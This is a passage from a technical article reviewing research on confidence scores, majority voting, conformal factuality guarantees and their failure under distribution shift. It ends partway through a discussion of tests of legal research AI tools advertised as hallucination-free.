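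Henry and colleagues explain the two weak results separately. In the majority vote, the runs often agreed on a cautious but wrong verdict such as "no issue found", so high agreement was associated with errors. They argue that Opus corrected so many mistakes in the full pipeline that too few remained for any score to predict, and they call this good news.

The second explanation is right about the statistics. With four errors in 100 cases, an AUROC of 0.41 has a margin of error of about 0.3, so the true value could be anywhere from well below chance to about 0.7. But four wrong diagnoses still got through, and there is no evidence that the composite score could have caught them. The low error rate is also less certain than it looks, because Sonnet and Opus had helped write the reference diagnoses, and the test compared the frames each diagnosis cited instead of checking whether it named the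 right cause.

The result for the majority vote is more informative because it is based on about 26 errors. Its margin is about 0.13, which is consistent with a weak signal but not a strong one. The explanation about shared caution is convincing here, since a single Sonnet run missed 22 of the 104 faults and the majority vote missed 52.

Henry and colleagues suggest using the composite score to find difficult captures instead of wrong diagnoses, but the evidence for this use is weak. Of the 103 cases with a score, 92 fell below 0.5, and the evidence part of the score was low in all 92. Henry and colleagues attribute these low values to a flaw in the prompt, because Sonnet often failed to mark evidence as supporting its verdict when that verdict was anything other than a fault. Scores lowered by this flaw don't measure how difficult a capture is.

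The same flaw shows that the composite does depend on the model's assessment of its own work. The program checks that the cited frames exist, but the model marks which evidence supports its verdict. In another case, a device tried a secure address lookup, got no reply, and then succeeded with an ordinary one. Sonnet cited real frames, which would all pass the existence check, but wrongly concluded that the lookup had failed.

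### Why runs agree on the same mistake

Agreement between runs is good evidence only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three runs are each wrong on 10 percent of questions. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on one question in 1,000. But suppose a misleading source causes all three to make the same mistake on 8 questions out of 100, and each run also gets two questions wrong that the others get right. The runs then agree on 94 questions and are wrong on 8 of those, an error rate of about 9 percent, which is hardly better than the 10 percent of a single run.

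Shared mistakes are common. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers, with 50 samples per question. On a set of graduate-level science questions, one model's samples agreed strongly in 77 percent of cases, and 48 percent of those majority answers were wrong. When Ding changed the order of the answer options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50 to 29 percent, which suggests that some of the agreement came from the model favouring certain positions, regardless of content.

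Reasoning before answering can make errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two sizes of the Qwen3 model with their reasoning mode on and off. At each size, both modes use the same trained model, so differences in training cannot explain the results. For each question, Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers chosen at random are the same. If a model gives five wrong answers and four match, the probability is $(4 \times 3)/(5 \times 4) = 0.6$.

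This probability rose in all ten comparisons, across five tests and both model sizes. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made errors rarer, which roughly cancelled the harm to majority voting. But the remaining errors were harder to tell from right answers, because the runs agreed on them. Althoubi cites Tan and colleagues (2025), who found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on errors the model repeated every time.

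Adding other models helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models are both wrong, they would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. Real models matched much more often than that, and two related Llama models matched 97 percent of the time. Models from the same developer tended to share mistakes, and so did more accurate models, which builders are most likely to choose.

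*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that majority voting can fail when models make the same mistakes. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not reliably identify it.

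PROBE had the same problem in its worst cases. All nine of Sonnet's diagnoses and Llama's second opinion agreed on the wrong verdict, so every agreement signal favored accepting it. Opus corrected most of these cases by comparing the diagnoses with the capture, which a more elaborate vote count could not have done.

### BITEM and the count of verified passages

A system can also compute its confidence by counting evidence instead of agreement. In *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task*, Knafou, Mottin and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses a collection of about two million passages to answer questions about films. They entered it in NTCIR-19, an evaluation where teams run their systems on the same questions, and the organisers scored 64 of its answers.

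A language model searches the collection and records claims, each with a quotation from a passage. The program checks that the quotation appears in the passage, and two entailment models check that it supports the claim. The system normally accepts an answer only when verified claims come from at least two passages, although one very strong passage can be enough. The model cannot submit a confidence. The program calculates it from the number of passages with verified claims, adjusted for how much wording they share with the answer.

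The system repeats this process three or four times per question. It hides the passages it recorded in earlier rounds, so it must look for other evidence in each new round. The team's best official run chose the answer with the highest confidence from any round and got 59 of 64 questions right (92 percent), which placed it sixth of 25 runs for accuracy.

The confidence scores did much worse. In the run that used only the first pass, their AUROC was 0.463, slightly below chance. Twelve of the 13 answers with confidence below 50 were right (92 percent), as were 46 of the other 51 (90 percent). The published scores imply that confidence averaged 84 on wrong answers and 81 on right ones.

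Knafou and colleagues conclude that their score measured how much the model had read rather than how well the evidence supported its answer. The system's stopping rule probably contributed, because the program told the model to submit an answer as soon as two claims supported it. An easy question could therefore end after one search with little evidence on record, while a harder question could leave a longer record and still end in a wrong answer.

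An answer can be wrong even when its evidence is verified. In the best run, the system was asked which food is associated with the film character Hannibal Lecter, and it answered "fava beans" with a confidence of 100. The expected answer was "Liver with Chianti". The system had found the right passage and correctly quoted the line in which Lecter mentions the liver, the beans and the wine, but it copied the wrong part into its answer.

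The system made another kind of error on four counting questions. Different passes proposed different numbers, such as 8 and 18. Each pass counted the items it had found, and every item was correct, but no check established that the list was complete. If a user asks how many films an actor made and the system finds 8 of 18, it can verify all 8 and still give the wrong total. On all four questions, one of the passes had the right number, but the system chose another.

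Another error came from how one run combined passes. It added up the confidence of every attempt at an answer, including attempts that the release check had refused. A wrong answer received 100 points from an accepted attempt and 77.1 from a refused one, so it beat the right answer by 177.1 to 100.

### Rules written after the test

The length of the model's longest stretch of reasoning predicted errors better (AUROC 0.707) than the number of tool calls (0.586) or the number of different searches (0.559). Longer reasoning was more often followed by a wrong answer. These figures rest on only six wrong answers, so each has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, and the ranking could easily change with another set of questions.

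Knafou and colleagues used this signal to give an answer a confidence of 100 if its longest stretch of reasoning is shorter than the median for all the questions, and 0 otherwise. The published scores imply that 32 of the 33 answers marked 100 were right, as were 26 of the 31 marked 0 (about 84 percent). The rule therefore marked five of the six errors 0, but it also marked many right answers 0, and the one error marked 100 was false confidence. A live system would also need to take the median from earlier questions, because it has to score each answer before later questions arrive.

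A second rule uses several passes. It sets confidence to 100 if at least two passes reached the answer independently, 50 if there were several proposals but no such agreement, and 0 if only one pass made a proposal. A pass that got stuck could adopt an earlier pass's answer, so the rule counts an adopted answer as 0.35 of a vote. This version got 60 questions right, and its score on the organisers' confidence measure, which is flawed, rose from 0.49 to 0.70.

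Knafou and colleagues devised both rules after studying the system's errors on 64 questions, then tested the rules on the same questions. The results therefore show that the rules fit these questions, but not how well they will work on others. The team acknowledges this and proposes fitting a regression on a separate collection, which would leave the 64 questions for a proper test.

In a comparison run, a model chose among the answers from all passes and stated its own confidence. It also got 60 questions right, but its confidence on the four wrong answers averaged 82.5. Replacing the model's stated confidence was reasonable, even though the first replacement was no better.

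### How closely the passage resembles the question

A system can also judge the evidence before using it. *MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether detectors can tell true medical answers from altered versions that differ by about one word, such as "with" or "without" head injuries. It scores detectors by macro F1, which averages performance on true and altered answers. A detector that labels every answer the same way scores about 33.

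One strong model scored 91 with the correct passage but only about 35 with a deliberately wrong one. That was lower than its score with no passage at all, because the model relied on the passage it was given.

Kwok and colleagues added a gate that measures the similarity between the question and the passage by the distinctive words they share. If the similarity is low, the system declines to answer and passes the case to a person. When half the passages were correct and half were wrong, the gate raised the score on answered cases from 61.0 to 74.2. The average similarity was 0.37 for correct passages and 0.03 for wrong ones, so the two were easy to separate.

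That separation is much easier than it would be in most real systems. A search tool selects passages because they resemble the question, so the wrong passages it returns usually resemble the question too. For a question about head injuries in adults, it might mistakenly return a study of head injuries in children, which shares most of the same words. Kwok and colleagues deliberately used wrong passages because ordinary search on their collection almost always found the correct one, and they acknowledge that the test only approximates real use.

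To achieve this gain, the gate must have declined about half of all cases or more, since correct passages made up 99 percent of the cases the system answered but only half of the mixture. Even then, a score of 74 leaves many wrong decisions. The model can still misread a correct passage after the gate has removed those on the wrong subject.

### Limiting confidence by source

Some builders cap a claim's confidence according to its source. In Cochinescu's *Truth for Believable AI* (2026), the program records whether each claim came from the model's training, a search, an inference or the user. It may state a retrieved claim plainly if its confidence is high. It must hedge or withhold an inferred claim, however high the confidence, and must hedge anything the user has told it.

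If the program records sources correctly, such a cap guarantees that no inferred claim will be worded as a flat statement. But users will take a hedge to mean that the claim is less reliable than an unhedged one, and the cap does not ensure that.

Cochinescu tested the rules with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the capitals and continents of 60 countries. The full system stated falsehoods flatly in 1.8 percent of cases, compared with 8.7 percent for a version that stated everything flatly. Most of the improvement came from declining or hedging low-confidence answers. A version that did this without using sources stated falsehoods flatly in 3.1 percent of cases, and its 1.3-point difference from the full system was smaller than the margin Cochinescu had set in advance as meaningful.

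The caps may even have made the hedges less useful. The strength of the wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.653 with the caps and 0.715 in a simpler version without them, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The likely reason is that the program hedged many reliable claims. Of the 660 answers with the milder hedge, 96.8 percent were right. Inferences made up 609 of the 660, and in most of these the program had worked out a continent from a capital.

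In *Grading the Narrators*, Raja (2026) applies a stricter cap to claims that pass through several programs. The method comes from hadith scholars, who judged reports about the Prophet Muhammad by the reliability of everyone who had passed them on. A claim normally gets the grade of its least reliable link, and a missing link limits the grade too. Independent chains that support the same claim can raise its grade.

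In a test on claims from physics textbooks, some of which Raja had deliberately corrupted, the system released no corrupted claims. But it released only 4.8 percent of the claims, and the test assumed a human reviewer who never made mistakes. The system also failed to grade the least reliable program in the chain, which corrupted 18 percent of its claims, because it had too few examples from that program. A cap based on past reliability needs enough history for every source and subject.

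Raja's rule for supporting chains has the same problem as a vote between models. The program does not count two chains as independent if they share a model family or an original source, but two textbooks that repeat the same old mistake would still pass this check.

### When a signal changes direction

High token probability indicates a right answer in some systems, but in Cochinescu's test, a version that relied on it had an AUROC of 0.41, compared with 0.66 for a version that relied on agreement between samples. In one case, the model wrongly gave a country's former capital with an average token probability of 0.94. The caps contributed to the low AUROC because they held back accurate inferences while letting fluent errors through. Without the caps, token probability gave an AUROC of 0.57. The test also covered only 60 facts, so 0.41 may not really be below chance.

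Althoubi provides stronger evidence that a signal can reverse. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability for the answer predicted that it was right when reasoning was off, but that it was wrong when reasoning was on. The model's weights were identical, so a builder could turn a useful signal into a harmful one just by turning reasoning on.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, offers a plausible mechanism. Once a model has written out its reasoning, the probability it assigns to its answer mostly reflects how well the answer fits that reasoning. If the model has just written that a picture shows seven birds, "seven" becomes a very likely next word even if there are eight.

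The length of deliberation is also less reliable than its success in BITEM suggests. *U-Space* (2026) found that reasoning was longer for wrong answers on all four of its tests, with median lengths 1.33 to 4.79 times those for right answers. But the lengths overlapped too much for length alone to show whether a particular answer was right. In Althoubi's experiments, length reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one test, with a model that had no training in reasoning. A result that strong on one test does not justify using the same cut-off on another.

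Combining several signals does not necessarily solve the problem. Althoubi trained a combination of six signals on mathematics problems and found that it gave no improvement on the four other tests. The regression that Knafou and colleagues propose could have the same weakness, because its weights could be right for film questions and wrong for medical ones.

A builder who changes the model, its settings or the kind of question therefore needs a new set of labelled answers. Suppose a logistic mapping gives 95 percent to high scores and 70 percent to low ones, and a model update reverses the signal, so that high-scoring answers become the most likely to be wrong. The program will still compute the score correctly, but it will give those answers 95 percent. If the builder refits the mapping on the new answers with isotonic regression, which does not allow accuracy to fall as the score rises,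 every answer will get roughly the same probability. The user will then at least see that the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

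## Setting a threshold on calibration data

Someone has to choose a cut-off on the confidence score, below which the system declines to answer, and even a cut-off that looks strict may let through many errors. Conformal methods choose the cut-off using calibration data, a sample of questions for which people have already checked the system's answers. Under one assumption about the data, a short proof then gives an upper limit on the average error rate. The limit holds for any confidence score, including all those in the previous section, though a poor score makes the system withhold more answers.

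Two papers introduced this approach for hallucinations in free text. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove doubtful claims from an answer and keep the rest. Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, withhold the whole answer when the model's repeated answers don't agree enough.

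### From single claims to a threshold

Suppose a model writes that Abraham Lincoln was the 16th president of the United States, led the Union in the Civil War and was born in Idaho. A program splits this into three claims and scores them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The system keeps only claims that score above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, it keeps all three, including the false claim about Idaho (Lincoln was born in Kentucky). At 0.4, it removes the false claim and keeps the other two. The lowest safe threshold for this answer is therefore 0.4, the score of its highest-scoring false claim. An answer with no false claims has a lowest safe threshold of 0.

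The builder works out this threshold for every calibration question, so someone has to check every claim in every calibration answer. With 99 questions and an error level of 10 percent, the builder sorts the 99 thresholds and uses the 90th smallest. At that setting, at least 90 of the filtered calibration answers contain only true claims, and up to nine still contain a false one.

Now a 100th question arrives, with its own unknown lowest safe threshold. If the 100 questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new question's threshold is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 lowest. In that case the builder's threshold is high enough for the new question, and every claim that survives is true.

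For $n$ calibration questions and an error level $\alpha$, the builder uses the $k$-th smallest threshold:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad \Pr(\text{all released claims are true}) \ge \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The brackets mean rounding up. Mohri and Hashimoto also prove that, if no two thresholds tie, the success rate exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$. In that case, a builder who sets an error level of 10 percent and uses 99 calibration questions should expect between 9 and 10 percent of outputs to contain an error.

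The formula uses $n+1$ because the new question is ranked along with the $n$ calibration examples. Omitting this correction matters when calibration data are scarce. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) set thresholds from 25 examples with a target of 90 percent. The corrected rule achieved 92 percent on average, and the uncorrected rule achieved 85 percent. With about 200 examples, the difference nearly disappeared.

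Very low error levels need many more calibration questions. At 0.1 percent with 998 questions, $k$ is 999, but there are only 998 thresholds to choose from, so the proof supports only an infinite threshold, which removes every claim. With 999 questions, $k$ is still 999, so the system can retain something, but it has to use the highest threshold in the calibration set. If any of those 999 answers contains a false claim with the maximum score, the system again has nothing to release.

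Conformal abstention uses similar arithmetic for whole answers. The builder picks a threshold at which

$$\frac{(\text{wrong answers released in calibration}) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 99 calibration questions and a 10 percent level, the rule allows nine wrong answers. At a 0.1 percent level, a system would need 999 questions to meet it, even if it released no wrong answers.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested their filter on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves, having found extensive errors in earlier work that relied on crowd workers. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. The filter raised this share to about 80 percent by removing around half of the claims. On questions people typed into Google, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points by removing about a quarter of the claims. On mathematics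 problems, it made a similar gain by removing about a tenth.

Filtered answers can contain little information. After filtering, a paragraph on Zamfir Ralli-Arbore contained only the years of his birth and death and the statement that he was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia.

### What the average leaves out

An empty output contains no false claims, so the guarantee counts it as correct. Suppose a system handles 1,000 questions, returns nothing for 500 of them, and includes an error in 100 of the other 500. Ten percent of all outputs contain an error, as promised, but 20 percent of the non-empty ones do. In general,

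$$\Pr(\text{error} \mid \text{answered}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{error})}{\Pr(\text{answered})}.$$

A system that declined 900 of 1,000 questions and got the other 100 wrong would still satisfy a guarantee that at most 10 percent of all questions get a wrong answer. Conformal abstention has this weakness too, because it averages over all questions and counts an abstention as no loss. Someone who reads "90 percent guaranteed" next to an answer will almost certainly take it as the chance that this answer is right. *COIN*, by Wang, Duan and colleagues, addresses the error rate among answered questions, which statisticians call the false discovery rate and which is more relevant to most users.

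Errors can also be concentrated in one subject. Suppose nine in ten questions are about films and the rest are about medicine. If 5 percent of the outputs about films and 55 percent of those about medicine contain an error, the average is still 10 percent. *Statistical methods for assessing the factual accuracy of large language models*, a talk abstract from Bay Area Science, criticizes Mohri and Hashimoto's method because the filter may be more trustworthy on some topics than on others.

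A builder can calibrate separately for topics chosen in advance, if each has enough data. At an error level of 1 percent, 20 topics would need at least 99 questions each, or 1,980 in total. No amount of data makes the guarantee hold for every individual question. Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that exact guarantees for each case are impossible without assumptions about the data (recounted in Hu and Su, 2026, *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*).

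The average also covers many possible calibration sets, but a builder has only one. A set with unusually hard questions gives a threshold stricter than necessary, while one with unusually easy questions gives a threshold that is too loose. With 99 questions, a 10 percent level and no ties, the true error rate behind the chosen threshold follows a Beta(10, 90) distribution. It lies between about 5 and 17 percent for 95 in 100 calibration sets. With 999 questions, the range narrows to roughly 8 to 12 percent.

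Builders who want more assurance can use a high-probability bound. For example, they can require that at least 95 percent of calibration sets give a threshold whose true error rate is 10 percent or lower. With 99 questions, they would then have to use the 95th smallest threshold instead of the 90th, and the system would withhold more. Alternatively, they can measure the chosen threshold's error rate in a separate final test.

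Finally, the guarantee uses the definition of "true" applied by the people who labelled the calibration answers. Mohri and Hashimoto accepted subjective statements and rejected unverifiable ones. If labellers relied on an outdated staff handbook, claims that repeated its errors would count as true. The proof also assumes that the program rejoins the remaining claims without adding or dropping any. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for this step.

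### How much information survives

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal filtering on systems that answer from supplied documents. The researchers gave the models suitable reference material for every question, so search errors could not affect the results. Their main questions covered 601 biographies, about 1,000 competition mathematics problems and 1,000 search queries. They compared many ways of scoring claims, at targets from 75 to 95 percent. OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano split the answers into claims and labelled each true or false, and the researchers compared a sample of its labels with human judgements.

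At high targets, every scoring method discarded many true claims, and many outputs ended up empty. The usual measure of factuality hides this, because it treats an empty output as a success. Chen and colleagues therefore propose four further measures:

- The non-empty rate is the share of outputs that keep at least one claim. It is the answer rate of a filtering system.
- Non-vacuous factuality is the share of non-empty outputs that contain only true claims.
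- Sufficient correctness is the share of outputs with enough correct information to answer the question.
- Conditional sufficient correctness is the same share, calculated only for questions where the answer was sufficient before filtering.

In the example with 1,000 questions, ordinary factuality is 90 percent, but the non-empty rate is 50 percent and non-vacuous factuality is 80 percent. Suppose 800 of the original answers contained enough information and only 320 of those still do after filtering. Sufficient correctness is then 32 percent, and conditional sufficient correctness is 40 percent. The filter can only remove information, so the conditional figure isolates its effect by excluding answers that were inadequate before filtering.

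The guarantee holds for any score, but a better score lets more useful claims survive. Larger scoring models did not reliably produce better scores. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 preserved sufficient answers as well as the 32-billion-parameter version on all three datasets. On the biographies, a small entailment model did about as well as the much larger gpt-oss-20b, using about a thirtieth of the computation for the same amount of text.

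### When later cases do not resemble the calibration data

The proof assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could swap places without changing their joint distribution. Questions picked at random from one stable stream satisfy this assumption. Kekatos and colleagues name a shift in the distribution as the characteristic failure of conformal guarantees. A new model or scoring method can cause such a shift even if the questions stay the same, because the thresholds compared in the proof depend on the claims and their scores.

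Chen and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4's answers to set thresholds for Qwen3-4B's answers, with the 50 labelled examples per dataset from Mohri and Hashimoto. Factuality fell below the target in several cases, especially at high targets, and the drop was largest for mathematics. Some entailment scores kept factuality on target, but only by discarding many more true claims, and they did not behave the same way with two other models. The guarantee held when the calibration and test answers came from the same model.

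In another test, they replaced some of the true claims in each answer with plausible false ones written by GPT-5-nano. They tried replacing none, 10, 25 and 50 percent, and factuality fell sharply as the share rose. The test is artificial, because few systems would suddenly make so many more errors, but it shows that a threshold set on accurate answers gives little protection if a model gets worse. Factuality returned to the target only when the calibration data also included enough false claims. When 25 percent of claims were replaced in the test answers, replacing 10 percent in the calibration data left factuality well below the target. Replacing 25 percent in both brought it up to the target, but far more outputs were empty.

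#### Changed settings

A model's operator can break the guarantee by changing common settings for how the model runs. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over its options. They tested eight small models on four tasks with fixed answer options.

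In tasks like these, a conformal method returns the set of options whose probability reaches a cut-off. The guarantee is about coverage, which is how often the set contains the right answer. A set with several options is a form of hedging, since it shows the user that the system could not narrow the answer to one.

A fixed cut-off can fail when the temperature changes. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and the right answer 0.2. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives about 0.94 and 0.06. A cut-off of 0.1 therefore keeps the right answer at temperature 1 but drops it at 0.5, even though the model itself and its ranking of the answers are unchanged.

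Doula and Mühlhäuser aimed for 90 percent coverage in a system with strong quantization and a temperature of 0.5, and calibrated it under each of 12 combinations of settings. The table gives coverage averaged over the eight models.

| Task | Same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
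| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by subject) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth task, choosing actions on a phone, coverage fell by only a few points on average. The effect varied between models, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target. A builder therefore cannot predict from one task how much a change of settings will matter on another. The models had at most about 7 billion parameters, but the arithmetic of temperature is the same for larger models.

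#### Other agents' opinions

In multi-agent systems, a model often reads the other agents' answers before giving its own. Hu and Su calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then showed the models the same questions with an invented conversation in which every other participant gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90 to 74 percent. When the participants disagreed with each other, or all gave the right answer, coverage rose slightly above the target.

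Coverage fell most on questions where the model was already unsure. Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor and examined questions where the right answer had barely been probable enough to enter the set. Coverage on these questions fell from 87 to 47 percent. Overall coverage was still 76 percent, so an operator who watched only that figure would have missed the larger drop.

This matters most when a program acts on any set that contains a single option and refers the rest to a person. When the conversation changed the combined predictor's answer from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer for 12 percent of the questions. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, the corresponding figure was 71 percent. In these cases, the mechanism meant to prevent false confidence produced it. A group that unanimously gives the wrong answer is a severe test, and newer models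 may resist it better, but Qwen2.5-32B was also the most confident of the tested models before it read the others' answers.

#### Harder errors

Goo and colleagues applied the conformal method to citations. A small model scores how well a passage supports the sentence that cites it, and the system flags low-scoring citations for review. The method guarantees that the system will flag at least 90 percent of unsupported citations. It does not limit the share of unflagged citations that are unsupported, which also depends on how common unsupported citations are.

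Goo and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 1,375 sentences paired with passages from the same research paper that did not support them. These pairs were easy to reject, with an average support score of 0.20. A threshold of 0.42 caught 90 percent of them, and the catch rate on held-out pairs of the same kind matched the target. The researchers then applied the threshold to 71 harder cases, in which people had judged that a passage on the right topic did not support the claim. These scored 0.50 on average, and the system caught only 37 percent of them. Even a threshold calibrated to catch 98 percent of the easy cases caught just 61 percent of the hard ones.

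The 37 percent figure comes from only 71 hard cases, so it has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is too small to explain the gap. Goo and colleagues chose cases close to the hardest a system would meet, and they expect real catch rates to lie between the two figures. Still, anyone who calibrates on randomly mismatched passages, the easiest examples to produce, will overestimate how many realistic errors the system catches.

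Calibrating on the hard cases raised the threshold to 0.83 and the catch rate to 90 percent. The system would then flag about 46 percent of the citations in real outputs for reviewers to read, compared with 3 to 6 percent for the two research agents tested at the original threshold. The bound is valid again, but with that much to review, a builder might do better to look for a scoring model that separates the hard cases.

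### Repairs and what they assume

Reweighting the calibration data can correct for a change in the mix of questions. Suppose 80 percent of the calibration questions are about films and 20 percent about medicine, but users ask about each equally often. The builder gives each film question a weight of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and each medical question a weight of $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$, then finds the threshold from the weighted data. This assumes that the system behaves the same way on each topic in use as in calibration, and that the builder knows the new proportions. Unequal weights also make the data less informative, so 100 questions weighted this way are worth about as much as 64 weighted equally. Reweighting cannot help if the calibration set has no medical questions.

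Reweighting could not fix the problem in Hu and Su's experiment because the questions were the same before and after, so every weight was 1. A builder could in principle treat the conversation as part of the question and weight by that, but would need to know how often each sort of conversation will occur. Calibrating each model separately did not fix the problem either, since three of the four models still fell short of 90 percent, at about 61, 72 and 74 percent.

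Worst-case calibration is simpler if a builder can list the conditions in advance. Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrated separately under each of their 12 combinations of settings and used the most cautious threshold. This restored coverage in nearly every case, whichever combination was in use, but made the sets larger. Mixing data from all 12 combinations into one calibration set worked much less well, with only 69 percent coverage on MMLU-Pro, because a threshold that is right for the mixture can be wrong for one combination within it. The worst-case method fails if the system runs under a condition missing from the list. An operator who controls the settings can avoid the problem by keeping them fixed and recalibrating before any change.

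New calibration data from actual use can correct for any of these shifts if later cases resemble the new data. Goo and colleagues recommend labelling at least 200 citations from the system that will use the threshold. When Hu and Su recalibrated on answers given under group pressure, coverage returned to 90 percent overall and 84 percent on the vulnerable questions, while the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. Most of the protection came from referring nearly every question to a person. A program that acts only on single-option sets would have acted on 3.6 percent of questions after recalibration, compared with 44.6 percent when the models answered alone under the original calibration.

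Online adaptation updates the threshold continually instead of waiting for a new calibration set. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a well-known version, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. Let $\alpha$ be the target error level and $\alpha_t$ the level that the system uses for question $t$. After each output, the program sets

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the output contained an error and 0 if it did not, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. With a target of 10 percent and a step of 0.005, each error lowers the level by 0.0045 and makes the system stricter. Each output without an error raises the level by 0.0005. The level holds steady only when one output in ten contains an error.

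This method does not need exchangeability. When the level reaches zero, the system declines every question and makes no errors, so the level can never fall much below zero. If the level starts at 10 percent, the total number of errors is therefore always less than a tenth of the number of questions plus 21. After 1,000 questions there can be at most 120 errors, even if the questions or the model have changed.

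The limit still applies to the long-run total, so errors can cluster. If the model suddenly starts to fail, the system could release about 20 wrong answers in a row before it stops answering. Each abstention then counts as an output without an error, which restores the system's allowance for errors. If the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, the system will eventually start answering again and make more errors.

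Online adaptation also requires someone to find out whether each output was right. A weather forecaster learns this the next day, but the marketing team in the conference example had no such check on its figure. If users report only the errors they notice, the program will count the errors they miss as correct answers and loosen the threshold.

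## What outside tests found about products sold as free of hallucination

In 2023 and 2024, suppliers of legal research tools advertised their AI products as avoiding hallucination. Lawyers had reason to want such a product because courts had begun to punish lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Casetext promised that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts" because it answered from known legal sources or not at all. Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext, wrote that it avoided hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw", its legal database. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

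*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three products of this kind, all of which use retrieval. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large collections of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, which like Westlaw belongs to Thomson Reuters, searches only guides and articles written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 without giving it any documents. They ran the tests in spring 2024, so the error rates do not describe the current versions.

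### How the researchers marked the answers

The test had 202 questions of four kinds:

- 80 were general questions, such as "What are the four fair use factors?"
- 70 concerned law that varies between courts or had recently changed.
- 22 rested on a false premise. One asked for a case in which a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach solar panels.
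- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote a court's opinion.

The researchers registered the questions publicly before running the test, so they could not choose them based on which ones the tools got wrong. They later reworded a few, but leaving those out lowered the hallucination rates by only one to four percentage points.

They first marked each response as correct, incorrect or a refusal. A response was incorrect if it contained any false statement, and correct if it contained none, even if it only partly answered the question. They then checked the citations in the correct responses and marked each response as grounded if valid sources supported its main claims, ungrounded if a main claim had no citation, and misgrounded if a cited source did not support the claim.

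A response counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, meaning that it made a false statement or falsely claimed that a source supported what it said. Refusals and ungrounded responses counted as incomplete. Only responses that were both correct and grounded counted as accurate.

To test the marking scheme, a fourth person marked 48 of the responses again, using only the written instructions. This person agreed with the original marks in 85.4 percent of cases, or 41 out of 48. Some agreement would happen by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

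$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. They obtained 0.77, which implies a chance agreement of about 37 percent. That is good enough to trust large differences between products, but a gap of a few points could come from the marking.

### Fewer hallucinations, but far from none

The table gives the results as percentages of all 202 questions. The last column leaves out incomplete responses.

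| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate, but only because Ask Practical Law AI so rarely gave a complete response. Counting only complete responses, it hallucinated about as often as GPT-4. Westlaw's tool was not clearly better than GPT-4 on this measure either, even though it could search the law and GPT-4 could not.

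The comparison may also be unfair to GPT-4. Magesh and colleagues told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary" so that its answers would resemble those of the legal tools. This probably made it decline less often, since the test of GPT-5-mini showed that such an instruction can greatly change how often a model abstains.

Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and Magesh and colleagues point out that a longer answer has more chances to include a false statement. A rough calculation suggests that length explains less than half of the difference. If errors were independent and equally common per word, a rate of 21 percent at 219 words would become

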